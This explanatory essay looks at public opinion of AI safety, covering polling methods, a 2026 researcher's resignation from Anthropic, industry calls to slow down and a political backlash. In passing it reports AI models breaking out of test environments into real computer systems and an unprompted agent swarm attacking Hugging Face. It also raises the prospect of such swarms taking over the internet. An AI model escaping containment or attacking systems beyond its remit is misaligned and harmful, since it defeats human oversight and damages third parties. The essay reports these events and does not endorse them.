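# How Different Audiences See AI Safety as a Cause

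## What counts as AI safety's reputation and how it is measured

AI safety is both a field of research and a public cause. Researchers look for ways to stop artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Supporters of the cause believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that governments and companies should act to prevent it. Their greatest fear is existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some fear systems that escape human control, while others worry more about people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain power over everyone else. Present harms such as job loss, fraud, bias and pollution are a separate matter, and many people worry about them without having thought about extinction.

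The demands range from modest to drastic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a memo on focus groups about AI risk, contains a fair sample of the modest ones: government tests of AI systems, a duty on companies to report worrying incidents, and a switch to turn a system off in a crisis. PauseAI, a protest group, wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general systems, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public strongly supports it.

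For years the movement's people worked mostly out of sight. They played an "inside game", in the phrase of Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and took research jobs at the leading AI companies or posts in government. Many of the early recruits and much of the early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI have since taken the argument to the public. (Transformer's own publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute.)

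The AI safety movement's allies have recently become more varied. The signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing camps where many people see two sides. The movement therefore has no clear boundary, and respondents may picture quite different people when a survey asks about "AI safety advocates".

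The cause reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS kept the statement short so that people who found the subject awkward to raise could sign it, and so that everyone could see how many others had signed.

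Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories to the statement on the day it was released. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk on a scale with nuclear war, which goes further than the statement. Signatories agreed only that the risk should be a priority, which a person can believe without thinking it is that large. CAIS also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, so public opinion was part of the case from the first day.

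### Four objects of opinion

Within the week the research group Rethink Priorities put the sentence to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it. A newspaper could report that as majority support for AI safety, and its readers would still not know what the majority supported. At least four things are in play:

- AI as a technology: whether people like it, use it, and expect good or harm from it.
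- The risk: whether they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and how likely they think that is.
- The policies: whether they want tests, liability, a pause or a ban.
- The movement and its people: what they think of the researchers, campaigners, funders and executives who raise the alarm.

In the strict sense, AI safety's reputation is what people think of the movement and the people in it. Opinions about other aspects of AI safety matter to the cause's standing, but they can't substitute for a measure of its reputation.

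Carol, an invented survey respondent, is 52 and keeps the books for a plumbing firm in Ohio. She uses a chatbot to write letters but dislikes it, mainly because she worries it will take work from her daughter, who has just trained as a paralegal. If a pollster asks whether AI might one day threaten human survival, she says she is somewhat concerned. She would gladly require companies to test their systems before release. But the people she pictures warning about extinction are executives who call their product dangerous and then sell it to her, and she trusts none of them. Her views are consistent, yet four pollsters who each asked one question could correctly count her as an opponent of AI, a believer in the risk, a supporter of regulation and a critic of AI safety.

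Real respondents show the same distinctions. In the first round of focus groups that Engagious ran, participants backed all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The conservatives among them did so even though warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not persuade them. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that polls on corporate conduct, found that among Americans who would support a pause in AI development, 21% most wanted companies to deal with data privacy and security, while 20% chose safety, loss of control or harm from AI. Some people who like AI also want rules. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact still thought government had done too little, ScienceBlog reported.

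Disagreement needs to be interpreted with the same care. When Rethink Priorities examined why some people disagreed with the CAIS statement, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and some of those accepted that it might do other harm.

### Who answers

Pollsters reach people in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw names, addresses or phone numbers at random, so each member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards.

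Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes how Pew recruits a probability sample. Pew mails letters to random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers at least 90% of the population, and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. About 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members Pew then approached took part. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3% of the people originally drawn. Random selection keeps people from volunteering themselves for the sample, but Pew still has to correct for who drops out.

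Opt-in panels are cheaper than random ones and can be about as accurate for some purposes, such as election polling. Their weakness is that some respondents click through anything to collect the reward. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In a later opt-in poll, 20% of young adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's random panel, which used identical wording. Such errors are concentrated among young respondents and in estimates of rare opinions, so opt-in polls may be misleading about how many young people expect AI to end the world.

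The poll on the CAIS statement also drew on an opt-in pool. Rethink Priorities removed people who failed attention checks, modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, and projected the result onto the whole population. This adjustment corrects for a sample with too many graduates, but does much less to correct for respondents who weren't really reading the questions.

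It also helps to know who wrote the questions. In *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, Jain (2026) complained that interest groups dominate issue polling, use loaded wording and withhold results they dislike. Rethink Priorities posted its poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. Both facts are reasons to want to see the full questionnaire, though neither invalidates the findings.

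### What wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, November 2026) compares five US surveys about AI, all based on probability samples. Four of them appear below, with figures from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026), *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) and *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center).

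| Survey, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% equal amounts |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% | 41% other answers |

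In the fifth survey, by Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

The share of optimists ranges from 9% to 34% across surveys within a single year. Quinnipiac's survey supports the claim that most Americans expect more harm than good from AI, but Gallup's does not, since 61% of its respondents chose another answer or none. Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, so it is safe to say that American opinion of AI leans negative. The size of the lead is much less certain, since it is almost six to one in Pew's survey and about eight to five in Quinnipiac's.

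Much of the difference comes from the middle option. Gallup offered "equal amounts" and half the public chose it. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, and its results were 16 points higher than Gallup's for harm and 25 points higher for good. People in the middle may lean slightly towards optimism, but Quinnipiac also asked about a different subject, people's own daily lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 16% expected AI to be good for society and 23% expected it to be good for them personally, so the personal question probably explains some of Quinnipiac's extra optimism. A clean test would give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

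Measured concern also depends on whether a poll asks about concern and excitement separately. Quinnipiac University did, and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans are both. Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, so its 52% and Quinnipiac's 80% can both be fair measures of concern.

Answers to questions about the risk depend even more on how the question is asked, perhaps because few people have a ready answer. In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities used a scale with worded options and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked instead for a percentage chance by 2100. The average was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. Any of these figures could be used in a headline. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September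 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and takes this to mean that most Americans believe in the risk. That seems too strong a conclusion, since being somewhat concerned about what could potentially happen implies very little about what a person believes.

Asking people only to accept or reject a statement introduces agreement bias, the tendency to say yes when they have no opinion or find the question confusing. The CAIS sentence is open to this bias because it is solemn and hard to object to. Rethink Priorities tested the sentence in two formats. In one, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In the other, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it, with more people neutral. The majority therefore does not depend on the word "agree". But both formats still encourage people to say yes, and a choice between two opposed statements would have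 been a harder test.

Another measure is salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues. A poll question about extinction makes respondents think about extinction, whether or not it was already on their minds. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI among their top two issues. The 6% is a better guide to what moves votes, so politicians have good reason to watch it.

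### How large a gap has to be

Even a perfect question put to a random sample gives a slightly wrong answer, because a different draw would have picked different people. The margin of error measures this. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of 100 such surveys would land within the margin of the true figure. For a share p among n people, the simple formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a gap between two separate groups, the uncertainty of both counts:

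margin of the gap = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose that 56% of one group and 49% of another are more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. With 1,600 people in each group, the second formula gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. The true gap then plausibly lies between 3.5 and 10.5 points, so the groups do differ. With 300 people in each, the margin is 8 points and the range runs from −1 to 15, so the gap could be due to chance in who happened to be surveyed. Many claims about young people, or about women in one party, rest on groups of about 300.

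Published margins are wider than the simple formula gives, mostly because of weighting. If a sample has half as many young men as it should, the pollster counts each of them twice, which also doubles the effect of chance differences in which young men answered. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect (Pew Research Center, *5 key things to know about the margin of error*). For Quinnipiac's 1,397 respondents, the simple formula gives 2.6 points, but the published margin is 3.3, about what an unweighted random sample of 880 would have. The Economist/YouGov (2026) published a margin of 3.6 points for an opt-in sample of 1,568, where the formula gives 2.5. A margin for an opt-in panel also assumes that weighting has made volunteers behave like a random sample.

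The 56% and 49% in the example are the shares Roser quotes from Pew's June survey for Democrats and Republicans. The survey's weighted margins of error for the two parties are 2.6 and 2.8 points, so the margin on the gap between them is the square root of 2.6² + 2.8², or 3.8 points. The 7-point gap is larger than that, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. These margins don't cover errors from question wording or insincere answers, which Pew Research Center says are much harder to quantify and rarely reported.

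## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the reaction to it, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. In seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" as they raced to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Within a week, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, and US officials had attacked effective altruism by name.

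Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but this time the summer's news had probably made people more willing to listen. OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In July, over 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees had also signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026).

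### The thread

Coxon's central claim was that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people at AI companies sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He denied that this was a marketing stunt.

Coxon gave different reasons why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic keep building AI despite the danger. He thought many at OpenAI have never fully taken in what is at stake. Those at Anthropic have, in his view, but they expect everyone else to behave worse, so they feel obliged to build advanced AI first. He called this a gamble that no private company should take on everyone's behalf. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon's complaint was that it can't withstand the pressure of the race between companies.

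He was hopeful that American companies would agree to slow down, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he wrote might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably refers to views, since X counts each time a post appears on a screen and one person can account for several. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the count at 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. By 25 September it had risen only to 173 million, so almost all the views came in the first five days. The people who followed the later argument about Coxon had therefore mostly either seen the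 thread already or would never see it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), publicly replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

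Hubinger's statement is good evidence that some people at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described, because it came from a senior employee with every reason to protect the company. It is much weaker evidence of how many do, since the Associated Press counted only two current Anthropic employees who had replied in agreement. It also can't establish that the belief is right, because it is a personal estimate. As the estimate spread, paddo changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030.

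Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon, and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### The companies answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On Saturday 12 September he published an essay of about 3,800 words calling for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack. The agents there did little damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

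He then proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of such an evaluator, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

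Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

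He accepted Coxon's case about the danger and the need for coordination, but not that Anthropic should stop. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he repeated the old argument that if careful companies hold back, authoritarian powers may get the technology instead. Coxon had resigned over nearly the same reasoning. paddo described the essay as a plan to keep building.

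*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the first endorsements the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted with some astonishment that the four biggest AI companies had all come out for a slower pace within nine hours.

The endorsements varied a good deal in what they committed anyone to. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected them:

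- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in.
- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and suggested that competitors test each other's models.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction correct and the details unsettled. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body, probably with industry funding.
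- Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already has the incentive, and the legal liability, to make its own models safe.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, saw no need for new laws or regulations.

None of the supporters offered to stop. Most of the industry had agreed to a principle, and two companies had agreed to a specific measure, though a reader who saw only the headlines might have thought the industry had sided with Coxon.

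Sceptics could also use the agreement to support their case, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that he was proposing to set the pace of a race he was winning. Carol, the invented bookkeeper who distrusts such executives, would have had no reason that weekend to trust them more.

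### What happened to public opinion

The best-known claim about the episode's effect comes from David Shor, who runs the polling firm Blue Rose Research. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports him as saying that AI's salience rose more in a week than it had in the past year.

The comparison is striking but hard to interpret without the underlying figures. Johnston's sentence citing it gives no survey question, sample size or percentage. Salience could mean the share of voters who name AI as a top issue or an average rating of the issue's importance, and the two can change quite differently. The phrase "more than in a year" also doesn't give the size of the rise. If, for illustration, the share of voters naming AI among their top two issues had risen from 5% to 6% over a year and then to 8% in a week, Shor's statement would be true even though 92% of voters still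 didn't name AI.

Concern about AI may already have been rising during the year covered by the September comparison. According to an automated summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), Shor reported in March that concern about AI had risen more since the previous year than concern about any other of 39 issues. If the September comparison used a similar series, the week's rise exceeded earlier rises that were themselves fairly large. But concern differs from salience, and the year Shor described in March only partly overlaps with the one in the September comparison.

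Blue Rose's earlier surveys suggest how it probably took the reading. A slide deck by Blue Rose Research (2026) draws on 6,265 people from online panels, surveyed over two days in December 2025. A survey that the research group Epoch AI (2025) commissioned from the firm included 5,660 adults, weighted to represent registered voters. With a sample of that size, a share of 6% has a simple margin of error of 0.6 points, and a change between two such surveys has a margin of about 0.9. Weighting would widen both somewhat, but a two-point jump would still be too large to put down to chance, so sample size is unlikely to be the main weakness.

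The firm's choice of questions has drawn more criticism. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, attacked an earlier Blue Rose report for leading with the 69% of Americans who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and for testing a political advertisement which claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF saw no credible basis for the 75% figure. It may well be right about the advertisement, but its objection is weaker against a tracking question, because a slanted question can still pick up a real change if its wording stays the same from week to week.

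Even a perfectly measured jump in a weekly figure could not be attributed to Coxon's resignation alone, because the same few days brought Amodei's essay, the statements by other executives and President Trump's remark that the whole thing was a hoax. To separate their effects, a pollster would need daily readings, or would have to ask respondents whether they had heard of the resignation and compare those who had with similar people who had not.

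Later polls do not show whether the rise in salience lasted, because they asked about AI's risks and pace rather than its importance to voters. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five polls from the year, in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Before the resignation, in a discussion at The Argument about what could make the issue a higher priority for voters, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis. The events of September suggest that a resignation can do so for a week, but it is still unclear whether the effect can last longer.

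### The backlash

Critics almost immediately attacked the people warning about AI as doomers and as woke, and called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Some claimed that the safety organisations were fronts for the movement's donors. Others thought the warnings were a "psyop" to manipulate the public, perhaps for the benefit of the big AI companies themselves.

The most prominent attack came from the government. In the week after the thread, an account belonging to the Pentagon's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recorded similar remarks. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI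 czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online on 21 September, gave a longer version. It compared AI safety to what the foundation calls the censorship industry, the researchers and officials who worked against disinformation on social media. It presented METR, the group Amodei had named, as part of a partisan class that poses as neutral. Its evidence was that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

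Some of what the critics said is true. Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left. But neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking for government approval of the most powerful models before release. Their support is hard to reconcile with the idea of a left-wing plot, although the article also quoted the charge that the movement hires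 Republicans for cover.

The timing of Coxon's departure counts against the psyop theory. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his equity vested. Someone who wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic would have done better to wait until November. This doesn't make Coxon right about the risk, but it does make it unlikely that he was paid to promote the company.

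### Johnston's study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, who tried to find out who was behind all this, is not a neutral observer, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. In an analysis published on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic, he asked whether this was earnest scepticism about a well-funded movement or a coordinated campaign by people with links to the AI industry and the White House.

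He used AI tools to search X for keywords, collect over 10,000 tweets, and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the narrative. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a doomer cult, that AI safety belongs to the woke left, that METR can't be trusted, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. He then plotted how often the accounts used each line of attack each day, and looked into who owned the busiest accounts.

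All nine lines had been around for a long time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thought Amodei's essay had probably drawn the attacks on METR. Much of the posting came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or the industry's political operatives. Johnston named the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, and the podcast All-In. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

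Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so the finding that they pushed it is uninformative. The share of them with industry ties is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 accounts attacked AI safety in September and that 50 of them had such ties. Professional advocates post a lot, so a search that mostly catches the busiest 60 accounts might well include 30 of those 50. Half the sample would then have industry ties, compared with 5% of all the critics.

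The timing is also weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign than it looks. If fifty critics who have never spoken to one another each complain about effective altruism once a week, they produce about seven posts a day between them. If a huge story then moves each of them to post daily, the total rises to fifty, and on a graph this would look the same as a coordinated campaign. A thread with over 100 million views could have that effect. The turn against METR fits the same explanation, since Amodei had just brought METR to the attention of everyone who disliked his plan. Roemmele and Adams fit it too, since they joined in heavily and nobody is known to have paid them.

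A comparison group would help show whether the critics coordinated. The spike in their posts would be weak evidence of coordination if posts by AI safety's supporters rose just as steeply in the same days, or if these critics had reacted similarly to earlier big stories about AI. Direct signs would be stronger evidence, such as many accounts using the same odd phrase within minutes, a shared briefing note, or payments for posts. Johnston suspects that somebody planted some of the tabloid stories about safety advocates, and direct evidence of this kind, unlike tweet counts, could settle that claim.

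Most of the charges predate September. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote of the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism during an earlier contract dispute with Anthropic, in a statement reproduced in *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forlini lists those words alongside the September attacks, which makes the campaign look more sudden than it was. Pirate Wires warned in August about the fortune that might flow from AI employees' shares into causes they favour, and Johnston said the arguments had been simmering. In September the volume of criticism grew and the White House joined in.

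The study supports the more modest conclusion that organisations with a financial or political interest in light regulation were among the loudest voices in the backlash. Readers of those accounts should know about that interest. Part of the effort was plainly organised, since the White House publicly shared a Pentagon slogan. But the counts don't show whether companies and officials planned the wider backlash together, or how much of it would have happened anyway.

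The other side also describes its opponents as organised. Before Johnston published, Sacks, who co-hosts All-In, had argued that groups linked to effective altruism were pushing for tougher rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors. The administration similarly explains its hostility by saying that the movement's view of the risk would put the country behind China. This argument is about the consequences of regulation, and it could be sound even if every account that repeats it is paid to. Johnston concedes that AI safety also has many well-funded groups, and he thinks they deserve scepticism too.

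The two main accounts disagree about whether the attacks worked. Johnston thought they were working in many ways, and pointed to the politicians who had taken them up. Forlini thought anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited the Politico poll. But a single poll can't show growth, and that one asked about the risk, while the officials were attacking the people who warn of it. To find out whether the campaign damaged the movement, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about people in the movement before 8 September and again after the slogans.

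## The American public in the polls of 2026

Within about six weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation, pollsters asked Americans in four national polls about the dangers of AI and what to do about them. All four polls led to headlines about a worried majority. The less quoted answers are a better guide to what the public thinks of AI safety, because people can worry a great deal about AI without sharing the movement's particular fears.

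CBS News published its poll first, on 18 September. Its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want development to slow down but not stop. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University released its poll on 30 September. Ipsos then questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October for ABC News and The Washington Post, with a margin of error of 2 points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) led with the 57% who called AI bad for society.

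AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, and Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers. CBS News conducted its May AI survey with YouGov, whose panel is opt-in. If it used YouGov again in September, its figures from that poll warrant a little more caution than those from the other three pollsters.

### How many people fear extinction

In an autumn poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all, so the very concerned outnumbered these two groups combined.

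Other pollsters asked how large or likely the risk was, rather than only whether people were concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Ipsos asked in October whether the risk of extinction was high, and a third of Americans said it was. In early summer, Jain asked registered voters whether extinction was likely.

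| Source, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About 67% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
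| Jain, May–June | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |

The polls used different samples and dates, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Overall, though, about a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious prospect, and roughly another third are uneasy about it but don't think the risk is high. Even the lower figure is high for a belief that sounded like science fiction to most people a few years ago.

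Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans who use AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents that do so. Humans were the greater worry for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. The poll came about three weeks after a thread and an essay that were mostly about systems escaping control.

Some of the 52% are within the movement's reach, since some of its researchers work on the risk that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe. But "harm to humanity" is vague, and one respondent may have had an engineered plague in mind while another was thinking of scam calls. The 33% figure is easier to interpret and is probably the better estimate of how many Americans put loss of control first.

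### Before and after September

Quinnipiac's polls show no sign that the events of September turned people against AI. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The share expecting more good stayed at 34%. If the September sample was about as large as the March one, the margin of error on the change is nearly 5 points, so the 2-point drop doesn't show a real shift in either direction.

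Views about pace look similarly steady. In a February Pew survey reported by The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was moving too fast, or about 63% of adults. AP-NORC's 64% came seven months later, after the resignation, the chief executives' statements and the government's attacks on the movement. The two organisations may have worded the question differently, but both used random panels, and the similar results suggest that most people who wanted AI to slow down in September had wanted it for some time.

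This is compatible with the sharp rise in salience that David Shor reported, since people can think about a subject more often without changing their minds about it. The question about human survival would measure Coxon's effect better than the one about daily life, but only with a figure from before the resignation, and Quinnipiac's release didn't include an earlier figure to compare with the 73%.

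The larger changes came earlier, and pollsters disagree about when. In Pew's series, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since, as McClain and Park showed. Roser compared only the first and last years, and found that the ratio of concerned to excited people had gone from about two to one to more than five to one. That is correct, but a reader could easily picture five years of steady souring, when nearly all the growth in concern came in a single year. (Pew also introduced the 2021 question with a short definition of AI, which it later dropped.)

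Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) noted that Quinnipiac's March figure of 55% was 11 points higher than in April 2025. But over roughly the same period, concern in the Pew Research Center (2026) topline rose only from 50% to 52%, which could easily be chance.

This may be partly because Pew offers a middle option and Quinnipiac doesn't. Someone who has moved from mild hope to mild worry can choose Pew's middle option both times, but has to switch answers in Quinnipiac's poll. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, also makes people choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its significant risks. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%. If this explanation is right, the firmly worried group has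 hardly grown since 2023, and the recent shift has been among people who had mixed feelings.

Meanwhile, more Americans were using AI. In the March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% said they had used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who said they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

Quinnipiac asked people which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two statements or had no opinion.

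The 77% who chose to stop or slow down in Quinnipiac's poll are noticeably more than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right. Some people with that view may well have picked "slow down" from Quinnipiac's list because it sounded moderate next to a full stop. So 64% is probably the safer figure for discontent with the pace.

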